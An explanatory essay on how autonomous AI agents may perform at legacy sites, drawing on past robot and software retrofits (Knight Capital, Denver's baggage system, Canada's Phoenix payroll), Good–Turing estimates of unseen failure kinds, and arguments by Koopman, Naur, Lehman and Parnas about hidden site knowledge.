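# Autonomous agents in legacy environments: what past robot and software installations predict

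## What a legacy site is and why no two are alike

A site is any place where someone puts a system to work. A legacy site is one that has run for years on old equipment and software that few people now fully understand, such as a factory, a hospital ward, an office or a company's program code. People mostly install robots and business software at sites that others built earlier for another purpose, and engineers call such an installation a retrofit. People are now putting AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between them, to work in the same places. The history of retrofits is the closest thing we have to a record of how these agents may perform.

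The old systems at such a site are called legacy systems. The term dates from 1990 in the computing literature, according to *Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud an empirical study* (2020), which repeats an early definition of them as large software systems that "we don't know how to cope with" but that are vital. Age is only one factor, since even fairly modern web systems count once they no longer meet the needs of the business. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) adds that companies often retire systems without business value before they can become legacy systems, so the ones still running are there because replacing them would be expensive and risky. Only a few experts still understand them. A newcomer should therefore expect a legacy system to be important and poorly documented.

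Integration is the work of making a new system function with the equipment, software, rules and people already at a site. An integrator is a firm or team that does this work for pay, one site at a time. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy, and heard about integration problems throughout. Manufacturers went back and forth with integrators until a new line worked, then had to call them in again for small changes or broken components. One electronics manufacturer disliked depending on integrators, so it brought the work in-house and made several mistakes while learning to do it.

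AI companies have begun to employ integrators of their own. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a company whose "forward deployed engineers" work inside a customer's organisation and connect models to its data, tools, controls and processes. The company was to start with about 150 engineers and specialists. *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (Axios, 2026) reported that a further acquisition would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds. OpenAI evidently expects customers to need help fitting its models into their organisations.

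### How sites grow apart

Two sites may start with the same machines and software and have little in common ten years later. They may differ partly in their equipment. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that the industry used 17 to 20 different communication protocols, and a car manufacturer said many companies still ran hardware 15 to 20 years old. Local conditions can also prevent a site from using a feature the supplier designed. The electronics manufacturer mentioned above bought robot arms designed to work safely beside people, but kept them behind Plexiglass because the parts the arms handled had sharp edges.

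Software installations also come to differ over time. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) describes a program for running shopping malls that has been in service for over two decades. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The core has 819,000 lines of code, and the supplier adds modules to it as clients request them. The module that measures water and energy use is installed for 219 clients, and the purchasing module for 61, so two malls that use the program may well have different versions of it.

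The remaining differences between sites come from the people who work there. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that more than twenty years of Yahoo's decisions about security, sign-in and deployment were scattered across internal wikis, runbooks, word of mouth and many repositories (stores of a software project's code and its history). When engineers asked an AI coding assistant for help with a company-specific task, it gave generic advice that broke Yahoo's conventions until they corrected it. Yahoo still had people who could make those corrections, but where staff have left, workarounds remain after the reasons for them are forgotten. Somebody later patches around a workaround without knowing what it was for, and the next person is reluctant to change the patch as well.

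Reused fields and codes are the most treacherous of these changes, because the records they leave look perfectly normal. The following example is invented.

A wholesaler's order system has a status code, 40, which the manual defines as "awaiting fax confirmation". The company gave up its fax machines in 2009. Some years later, the warehouse needed a way to mark orders that customs officers were holding for inspection. Adding a new code would have meant changing every program that reads the list of codes, so a supervisor, who has since retired, told the staff to reuse 40. This worked because the nightly job that sends out invoices skips every order with status 40. The job was written that way because an order awaiting fax confirmation was not yet a sale, but the warehouse didn't want to bill customers for goods stuck at the border either, so skipping those orders was still correct.

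A newcomer, either a person or an agent, now has to tidy the order system. The newcomer finds 312 orders marked as waiting for a fax that will never come, looks up the code in the manual, verifies that the invoicing program agrees with the manual, and changes all 312 to "confirmed". Every test passes. That night the job bills 312 customers for goods they cannot have. Nobody was exactly careless, but the manual and the program were both out of date about what the warehouse meant by the code.

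Something similar happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. According to the market regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on a trade order, for a new purpose. The flag had once switched on a trading function that Knight stopped using in 2003. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, but a technician missed one server out of eight. On that server, the flag still switched on the old code, which sent orders to the market over and over. About 45 minutes of trading cost Knight more than $460 million.

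### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

An AI model in use meets conditions that its training data lacked. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that a camera system on a production line would often break down when a supplier changed something or the lighting shifted a little. Most such conditions are individually rare, but there are so many that one or another keeps occurring, which is why people call them a long tail.

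A condition can be rare in training and still be easy to recognise as unusual. A driver who reaches a junction with an absurd layout may never have seen one like it, but can see that it is absurd and slow down. Automated systems can't always do this. The remedy is clear in principle. More varied training data covers more of the rare conditions, and a system that can tell when conditions are unfamiliar can stop or call for help.

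Neither remedy helps much with a hidden fact. A hidden fact is something true of one site that determines the right action there, that no document states, and that the obvious records may contradict. The meaning of status 40 in the warehouse is an example. General training cannot supply such a fact because it exists only at the site, where someone has to discover it. The records also give no sign that anything is wrong. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, built a simulated company to test agents on facts of this sort. In one case, the sales system lists "timing" as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage of the company's service. An agent that reads only the sales system gets an answer that looks complete but is wrong.

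Program code also depends on unwritten rules. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a function that prepares a document search engine for use. The function ran without error but failed every test. Among other requirements, any such function had to enter its link to the language model in a shared register, where later stages of the program would look for it. Stages that found no entry silently used a default model. No file stated this rule, although the agent had all the source code its function depended on.

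A legacy site usually has both uncommon technology and conventions of its own. An agent can immediately recognise Visual Basic 6, even though the language is now uncommon, but it can't tell as easily what the staff of a particular mall mean by a particular field.

Hidden facts also differ in how much evidence they leave behind. Gruenbaum and colleagues made sure that some record in the simulated company always pointed to the fact, since otherwise their questions would have had no answer to grade. At a real site, such a record may not exist. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software agents and who reported that much of what an agent needs to know about a project had never been recorded. One remarked that "the model has no way to ask" why some piece of code looks the way it does, a question the builder was used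 to putting to a colleague.

### What agents can do, and two expectations of them

As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about five for a model released two and a half months before it. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,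 found that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Real jobs remain more demanding than tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

A time horizon measures the length of a task, but an unfamiliar site adds a separate difficulty. Changing a status code takes an hour, but it can be harder to get right than a week of new programming if it depends on something nobody wrote down. It is therefore unclear how agents this capable will handle ordinary tasks in unusual settings, and people who have thought about it have two opposing expectations.

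One view is that agents will run into the same problems as earlier robots and software, because those problems came from the sites, which have not changed. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the real understanding of a program, which he called its theory, is in its programmers' heads, and that the code and documents contain too little of it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that the model itself cannot learn this theory, so the programmer still has to know it. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that "access is not knowledge", meaning that being able to open every file does not help if the files lack what matters.

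Results from Jiang and colleagues also support this. Their agent solved 19.1% of tasks at the first attempt in specialised codebases, and giving it the source code of everything the solution depended on raised this only to about 23%. In the search engine case, the agent never looked for the missing rules and showed no sign of suspecting that there were any. The figures come from DeepSeek-V3.2, a model well behind the leaders of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often the best agents fail. How the agent failed is more worrying, because even a more capable agent has no reason to investigate if it notices nothing wrong.

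The opposite expectation is that agents will not repeat the record of past installations, because they can investigate a site themselves. Unlike a welding robot, a coding agent can read the maintenance log, search the code's history, and run the old program on test inputs to compare the results with those of its own code, all in an afternoon and at little cost. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's argument. It holds that because an agent forgets everything when a session ends, understanding of a program has to be stored outside anyone's head, chiefly in code, where others can inspect it and run it. This is an attractive argument about how people should write software from now on, but it is weaker as a description of software from 1998, which was not written for an agent to read.

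Better support comes, again, from Jiang and colleagues, who had the agent practise before the real tasks. They removed the body of an existing function, had the agent rewrite it, ran both versions on the same inputs and showed the agent where the results differed. The agent turned the differences into notes, and the system brought up each note whenever later work touched the relevant code. With this method the agent solved 16.7% more tasks at the first attempt than with the best rival method. So an agent can sometimes learn unwritten rules, at least where the old code still runs and its results can be compared with the agent's. This kind of practice would not reveal a promise that a salesman made on the telephone. For facts like that, some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed set their agents to pause and ask a person instead of guessing, though an agent can do this only when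 it notices that something is missing. In a follow-up survey, 83.5% of the builders who rated the practice thought it effective.

The two camps largely agree about well-documented sites. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), an account of one engineer working with agents in an old corporate codebase, lists documented constraints among the conditions that favour the arrangement and undocumented legacy code among those that count against it. The camps disagree about whether the hidden facts in undocumented places have left traces that an agent can reach, and whether the agent will look for them when nothing appears to be wrong. In the invented example, such a trace existed. A single query would have shown that some of the 312 orders supposedly waiting for a fax were only a few days old, but the newcomer would have had to think of running it.

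## Why unfamiliar conditions keep turning up

After a year at a site, an agent or a robot has met the common conditions many times and some of the rare ones once. Its log doesn't include the conditions it has yet to meet, but operators can estimate how often these will turn up by counting the conditions that have occurred exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that have not occurred at all. Ecologists use this idea to judge how many species they have missed. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

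### Estimating the unseen

Suppose a site's staff log every surprise and sort the entries by kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is N₁/n, where n is the number of entries and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a log of 500 surprises has 120 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 120/500, or 24%, so about a quarter of the next surprises will be of kinds not in the log.

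To see why this works, imagine adding one more entry to the log. The added entry is of a new kind exactly when it is a singleton, meaning that its kind occurs only once in the longer log. If the order of the entries is random, every entry is equally likely to be a singleton, so the chance of something new is the expected number of singletons in the longer log divided by its length. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) states this as an exact identity for averages. In practice only the existing log is available, so N₁/n is the natural substitute.

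With 500 entries, the estimate based on singletons is fairly good. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n, or a typical error of at most 3.5 percentage points. With 15 entries, the same formula allows an error of 20 points. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. Three answers appear only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. The true figure is 21%, but one singleton more or fewer would have moved the estimate by almost seven points. A team that has run an agent for only a week should not put much trust in an estimate based on its N₁.

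The estimate applies to any collection of examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses it on a model's training data, where the items that occur once indicate how much the data lacks. *STADS* uses it on fuzzing, which tests a program for faults by feeding it automatically generated inputs. There, N₁/n estimates the chance that the next input will produce something new. If no error has appeared, N₁/n also gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains, but only among the inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

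That last restriction matters at a legacy site because a log holds only the surprises that somebody noticed. If an agent gets a hidden fact wrong and nobody finds out, the mistake adds nothing to N₁ or n. Sorting the entries also takes judgement, since dividing them into finer kinds produces more singletons. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a "case" can be anything from a driving situation to a change in a small patch of an image. The theory also assumes independent observations from a fixed mix of kinds, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede may be unrealistic even for the words of a sentence. Errors in a log may not be independent either, since one faulty network switch can cause thirty strange errors in an afternoon.

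### How slowly experience helps

The unseen share falls as experience grows, at a rate that depends on how common the rare kinds are. In a power-law model, the frequency of the jth most common kind is proportional to 1/j^a, where the exponent a must be greater than 1 for the frequencies to add up to a finite total. The closer a is to 1, the more of that total comes from rare kinds.

After n observations, an observer has probably met most of the kinds with a frequency above 1/n. Those are roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds in the ranking. Adding up the frequencies of all the others gives

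unseen share ≈ constant × n^−(1 − 1/a).

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, with α in place of 1/a. The table shows the result for a hypothetical site where 24% of surprises are currently of new kinds.

| Exponent a | Reduction from 100 times the experience | Unseen share that remains | Experience needed for a tenfold reduction |
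|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 2.4% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 5.2% | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 2.5-fold | 9.6% | 100,000 times |

A site's log gives a rough value for the exponent a. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, under a power law, the share of kinds seen only once approaches 1/a as the log grows. If the 500 surprises in the illustration fall into 200 kinds, and 120 of those kinds appear only once, then 1/a is about 0.6 and a is about 1.7. Their formula for a sample of twice the size then predicts about 103 new kinds among the next 500 surprises. Even if the staff learned to handle all of them, about 18% of later surprises would still be new.

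Nobody has established whether surprises at factories or in office software follow a power law. A site with only a few hundred possible faults will run out of new ones much sooner than it would under one. The exponent has to be measured, and robot researchers have begun to measure such curves by training on more and more locations.

### Small errors at one site

The unseen share is an average over many events, but a single job at a legacy site may depend on dozens of local peculiarities, and a mistake with any of them can spoil it. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a job involves 40 peculiarities and an agent handles each correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of finishing the job without a mistake. If it handles each correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 96%.

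An agent's errors on a site's oddities are probably not independent. Many of the oddities have a common origin, such as a merger or a single supervisor's habits, so an agent that works out one may well work out the rest. An agent that is 98% accurate on each of 40 oddities averages 0.8 errors per run however the errors are distributed, but its chance of a run with no errors could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. The chance is 20% if no two errors ever fall in the same run, and 98% if the agent gets all 40 wrong in one run in fifty and none wrong in the others. At 99.9% accuracy, the range is only 96% to 99.9%, so independence hardly matters for a very accurate agent.

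The assumption that an agent is equally accurate on every item is just as doubtful. An agent that handles 39 peculiarities perfectly and always misreads the fortieth averages 97.5% accuracy but makes an error on every run. Hidden facts are likely to cause this kind of repeated error, because an agent that rereads the same misleading record will probably draw the same conclusion. Repeating the job doesn't help, and neither does having a second copy of the agent check the first one's work.

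### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, has made the best-known argument that testing has a limit of this kind. His NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), describes a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. A billion miles of tests would turn up about 1,000 surprises, and how much the developer gained by fixing them would depend on how many kinds there were.

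Suppose a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the car meets every kind about ten times during testing, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car meets only about 1% of them. After the developer fixes those, the car averages 1.01 million miles between unsafe surprises.

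The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes the two cars even though their total number of surprises is the same. The estimate is N₁/n, the share of surprises whose kind has occurred only once. It is close to zero for the car with 100 kinds of surprise. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one of a kind, so the estimate is about 99%. A supplier who reports only that it has fixed every failure so far has therefore left out the most important figure, which is how many of those failures had happened only once.

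Koopman chose the numbers to show what a heavy tail would do, so they are not evidence that driving has one. The slide on the real world is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", with the question mark in the original. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) criticizes discussions of the long tail of driving for neither defining it nor analyzing its properties, and attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways traffic scenes can vary. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) also makes a conditional claim, that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

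There is good reason to expect very many kinds of unfamiliar conditions, because a new situation may consist entirely of ordinary things, as Koopman stresses in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, so the car should stop, wait and then go. A person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it cannot contain every combination. Forty ordinary features make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The same is true of old business software, where a familiar tax rule, discount and currency may appear together in one order for the first time in ten years.

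*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that surprises can also cluster by date, weather, place or public event, so one defect can do a lot of damage before anyone can fix it. Similar clusters occur in offices, for example at the end of the financial year.

### Sites that change and documents that fall behind

All these calculations assume that the mix of conditions stays the same while experience accumulates. When the mix changes, earlier experience becomes somewhat less useful. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists this among the objections to calculating safety from miles driven, since any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. Three older arguments about software explain why sites keep changing and why their documents become outdated.

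Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system with Laszlo Belady, began to publish his laws of software evolution in 1974. The law of continuing change holds that a program used in the real world becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. The law of increasing complexity holds that these adaptations make the program more complicated unless someone works to prevent it. Programs need adapting partly because they change the businesses that use them. Once a warehouse has an order system, the staff arrange their work around it and then want it to do new things. Lehman's laws generalise from a small number of large systems, and they don't predict how fast any particular site will change. They do imply that conditions at a site in active use will keep changing, so an agent could never finish learning them.

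David Parnas argued in 1994 that software ages when its owners fail to update it as needs change. A program he built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. Software also ages when the people who update it don't understand the original design, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". In a passage reproduced by Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, he says that understanding such a program requires knowing both the original rules and the exceptions added later. After enough changes, the original designers no longer understand it, and the people who made the changes never did. Status 40 at the invented wholesaler is a small example, because the manual gives the rule but people only ever passed on the exception by word of mouth.

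Better documentation cannot completely solve this problem, according to Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that programmers hold a "theory" of their system, which he defined as the ability to explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why it is as it is, and see how best to fit in a change. In his view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

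Naur supported this with two cases. In the first, one group extended another group's compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine, with the full text, extensive notes and personal advice from the original group. In several major instances, the new group proposed patches that would have ruined the design, while the original group instantly saw a simple solution within the existing structure. In the second case, which is closer to integration, a supplier sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories and adapted it to each site's sensors and displays. The supplier's longtime programmers diagnosed faults from the annotated code and what they already knew. The customers' programmers had the documents and full guidance but still regularly got into difficulties that the supplier's programmers easily resolved.

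These cases support a weaker conclusion than the one Naur drew. The compiler's documentation covered at length the facilities that the newcomers overlooked, and Naur traces the customers' difficulties to a poor understanding of documents they had. In both cases, the readers had much of the necessary information in writing but failed to use it. An agent that can read everything and test its ideas against the running code might do better. Naur also argued that a theory depends on recognising similarities that nobody can put into rules, as with faces or tunes. This is a weak objection to models that learn to recognise faces without stated rules, though it was a strong one to the rule-based programs of 1985.

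Naur's point about the outside world holds up better. A program's text does not contain the business it serves, so somebody has to know which parts of that business matter and how they correspond to the code. Even a skilled programmer could not learn from the wholesaler's invoicing program what the warehouse staff mean by 40.

### What reasoning and asking can cover

The best reply to this argument is that an agent can handle a condition it has never met. It may be able to reason about what to do, or notice that it is lost and stop to ask. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* makes a more modest claim, that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. Agents that can finish a day's skilled work are clearly doing more than matching stored examples. If an agent dealt correctly with 95% of the new kinds of condition it met, the 24%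 chance of meeting one in the illustration would lead to mishandled surprises only 1.2% of the time. N₁/n measures novelty, and reading it as a failure rate assumes that the agent cannot reason about new conditions.

People often handle unfamiliar situations by noticing that something is wrong and slowing down. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that ran across the road and was invisible from the car. Koopman had no previous experience of this, but sensing that something was wrong was enough to gain time.

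Driverless-car companies employ remote staff whom a car can call when it is unsure. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help, which Koopman regards as far from solved because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. The helper must then understand the scene, have the time and controls to act, and make the right decision. Most of this is easier with an office agent, since a task such as processing an invoice can usually wait until morning. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposes a vehicle that can both cope with novelty and detect when it has met something unexpected.

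The reply is therefore convincing for conditions that are rare in training but recognisably strange. Better models should keep reducing this part of the problem, even if the tail is as heavy as Koopman suspects.

The reply is much weaker for hidden facts, because nothing prompts the agent to doubt itself. Reasoning more carefully from the wholesaler's manual and program would have led to the same wrong bills. Experience at other sites is also of limited use. If every hidden fact belongs to one site, each fact is unique in a log pooled from all sites, however long the log becomes. This corresponds to an exponent close to 1 in the power-law formula, at which further experience barely reduces the unseen share.

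A defender of the agents could reply that this depends on how the facts are grouped. Status 40 means a customs hold at one company, but staff at thousands of companies have given an old code a new meaning. An agent that has learned this general pattern could routinely check for it. The argument holds where the fact has left a trace, such as the dates of the 312 orders.

When the fact has left no trace, nothing looks wrong, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. A rule to ask about everything would wear people out. If 40 of a system's 2,000 fields and codes had an undocumented meaning, the staff would answer 1,960 pointless questions to get 40 useful answers. A rule to ask before any large or irreversible change would produce fewer questions and would have covered the 312 orders, provided that the question reached the right person. The programmers who look after the invoicing job would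 have confirmed the definition in the manual, but the warehouse staff, who mark orders with status 40 every week, would have known it was wrong.

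## Official inquiries into three failed installations

When a large installation fails publicly, auditors or regulators sometimes reconstruct how it happened. They can read internal emails and question the staff, so they describe the causes in more detail than most other sources do. Three well-documented cases are the baggage system at Denver's airport, the Canadian government's Phoenix payroll system and the trading software at Knight Capital. In each case the installers lacked facts about the site, and the accounts are detailed enough for us to ask who had those facts and whether a search would have found them.

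### Denver's baggage system

Denver began building a new airport in November 1989 to replace the congested Stapleton airport. The farthest of its three planned concourses was about a mile from the terminal. According to GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994), a briefing by the US Congress's auditors, the planners thought the site was too large for the usual conveyor belts and tugs (small tractors that pull baggage carts). They wanted an automated system that would get a bag from check-in to the aircraft within 20 minutes, and gave BAE Automated Systems a $193 million contract to design, build and test it. The airport was due to open in October 1993.

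Calleam Consulting's case study *Denver International Airport Baggage Handling System* (2008) attributes the late contract for the airport's baggage system to an industry custom. Airlines had always installed their own baggage equipment, so the airport's managers assumed that they would do so again, and in June 1991 United Airlines did hire BAE to equip its own concourse. The managers did not decide until that summer that they wanted a single system for the whole airport. They received three bids, none of which promised to finish on time. They rejected all three and approached BAE directly. The two sides settled the terms in three working sessions, without the airlines, and signed in April 1992, about 18 months before the deadline.

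By then the building's layout was fixed, so the baggage system was a retrofit even though the building was new. The designers had left space where they guessed the equipment would go, and estimates of the cost of altering the structure to suit the real system ran as high as $100 million. BAE therefore had to run its tracks round sharp corners, which put extra strain on the machinery. The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) reported that carts often tipped over at the corners and dumped their loads.

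The bags were to ride in about 4,000 carts on 17 miles of track hung from the basement ceilings, at up to 24 miles an hour. Belts dropped each bag into a moving cart, photocells detected bags and carts, and radio readers along the track helped more than 150 computers route each cart.

A bag at a check-in desk could not leave until an empty cart collected it. Carts picked up bags at more than 100 points, and the software had to predict how many empty carts each point would need before the bags arrived. If it sent too few to one point, bags piled up there while carts stood idle elsewhere. Engineers call this problem line balancing, and Calleam Consulting considers it central to the system's complexity. In the autumn of 1994, a year after the planned opening, BAE still had to add track, motors and software to get the right number of empty carts to the right places.

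*The baggage system at Denver* (de Neufville, 1994) argued that a novel and complex system has trouble performing acceptably when it runs near its capacity. The simplest textbook queue shows part of the reason. If bags arrive at random and loading times vary at random, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average loading time, where ρ is the share of time that the loading point is busy. A bag waits for four loading times on average when the point is busy 80% of the time, and for 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. Denver had a network of such points competing for the same carts, and its designers expected it to work well on the busiest days.

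In the tests, one fault led to another. GAO describes a photocell that could not detect bags piling up on a belt, so the system kept unloading bags onto the pile. When the system restarted after a jam, it had lost its record of which carts were full, so it loaded bags into full carts, and the bags that fell onto the track caused new jams. Carts also bumped into each other near the loading points and got out of step with the belts, so bags fell between the belts and the carts and wedged under the carts. In April 1994 the airport invited the press to a demonstration without telling BAE, and the reporters saw crushed bags with clothes spilling out. BAE later believed it had fixed the faults with the photocell, the full carts and the timing, but it still listed 72 tasks to finish before the next round of tests.

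The city missed opening dates in October 1993, December 1993, March 1994 and May 1994. That August it stopped waiting for the automated system and turned to a conventional one of belts, tugs and carts, at an estimated cost of about $51 million. This was also a retrofit, and builders had to cut holes in the terminal walls, enclose parts of a parking garage and change the tunnel ventilation to cope with exhaust fumes. The city also agreed to spend about $35 million on changes to the automated system.

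GAO estimated that the delay would cost about $360 million in total if the airport opened by the end of February 1995, which it did. Most of this was a $230 million operating deficit, which arose because the city had begun to repay the new airport's debts while all its passengers were still using the old one. De Neufville had expected United to make the automated system "work" by drastically reducing its complexity and performance, and United did roughly that. It used a simplified version for its departing flights only, and no other airline used the system. United abandoned it in 2005 to save $1 million a month in maintenance. The airline's manager in Denver told The New York Times that human baggage handlers made fewer errors than the computer ever could.

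Some of the information BAE lacked at the start was easy to find. The architects' drawings showed the corners, and the airlines knew they would have to handle skis and oversized bags. The airlines would presumably have said so if they had been invited to the negotiations. Instead, they asked for this capability after the contract was signed, and BAE had to redesign parts it had already finished.

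Nobody knew whether the software could keep all the pick-up points supplied with empty carts on a busy day, which was the most important question. No search would have answered it, because Denver's system was ten times as large as any other automated one. People with relevant experience could still make a good guess. Consultants hired by the city in 1990 advised that an integrated system was too complex to be feasible. Engineers from Munich airport warned that their much simpler system had taken two years to build, followed by six months of round-the-clock testing before opening. Several of BAE's own managers thought the job would take four years, and Westword's *Inside the Beltway* adds that electrical contractors who knew the details had doubts from the beginning. The airport's chief engineer reportedly decided that the system was feasible after seeing a large prototype in a warehouse,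 but the prototype could not show how the full network would behave in Denver's basement.

Denver is therefore weak evidence about hidden facts, because everyone could see that the system was far larger than anything before it, and several people predicted the likely problems. It is better evidence that a newcomer can't learn everything about a site by reading, since some facts don't exist until the new system runs there.

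### Canada's Phoenix payroll

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old payroll system that served 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It budgeted C$310 million for the whole reform, half of it for the software, and expected to save C$70 million a year. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the job was hard because more than 105 union agreements, together with other contracts, had produced over 80,000 pay rules, and the departments kept their staff records in 34 different systems. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, chose a commercial payroll program and hired IBM to adapt it. The resulting system, named Phoenix, had more than 200 custom programs to handle the pay rules and the connections between systems.

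In the spring of 2012, before building began, IBM put the cost of the software at $274 million, against an approved budget of $155 million. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that the three executives who ran the project never considered asking for more money. They worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, left others untested, reduced the staff, and cut the interval between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

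Retroactive pay processing was one of the postponed functions, and its omission turned out to be among the most damaging. If an employee is owed higher pay for standing in for an absent manager, but the form arrives after that period's pay has gone out, the payroll system has to recalculate a period it has already closed. Phoenix relied on receiving information as events happened, but departments routinely sent it late. For new employees, the request typically arrived 8 to 10 days after they started work. By 2017, about a quarter of all outstanding requests concerned "acting pay", the extra money for people standing in for a superior.

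The old system relied on about 2,000 pay advisers, who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. Between 2012 and early 2016 the government cut some 1,200 of these posts in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many experienced advisers did not move there, so many of the centre's advisers were new to the work. Under the old arrangement, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files. The planners expected each to handle 200 at the new centre and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015 advisers there were handling about 150 each, but the executives did not change the plan.

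The executives also had several chances to find out that the software was not ready. One was a trial run in a single department, which would have used a live version of Phoenix while the old system kept paying people. In June 2015 they cancelled the trial because Phoenix had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch. They found that 30 were missing, and that a fifth of the rest had failed their tests and had not been retested.

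In the last weeks before launch, senior officials received summaries that were more positive than the information behind them. Each department filled in a readiness checklist, and the procurement department turned the checklists into "dashboard" reports that rated every department ready. But the checklists described serious problems, including hundreds of employees who might receive the wrong pay or none. The procurement department could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings. An outside firm reviewed the system and also declared it ready, after interviewing only project staff. The consultancy Gartner, working for a different part of the government, reported on 11 February 2016 that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside the new one. Phoenix went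 live in 34 departments on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April.

By June 2017 the departments served by Miramichi had 494,500 outstanding pay requests, up from 95,600 just before the launch. In one pay period that April, about 51% of a sample of employees had an error in their pay. Across the government, 51,000 people were owed a total of $228 million, and 59,000 had been overpaid by a total of $295 million. The government had hired, planned to hire or reassigned close to 1,400 people to deal with the errors, more than the number of posts it had eliminated. To find the causes, the procurement department decided that it had to examine all 200 or so custom programs, and it had examined six by the end of June.

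#### What the installers did not know

The pay advisers had a working knowledge of how pay requests actually came in and how staff handled exceptions, which the project team lacked. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that the procurement department did not seek the departments' "extensive experience and knowledge" and never gave them the full list of planned functions to check.

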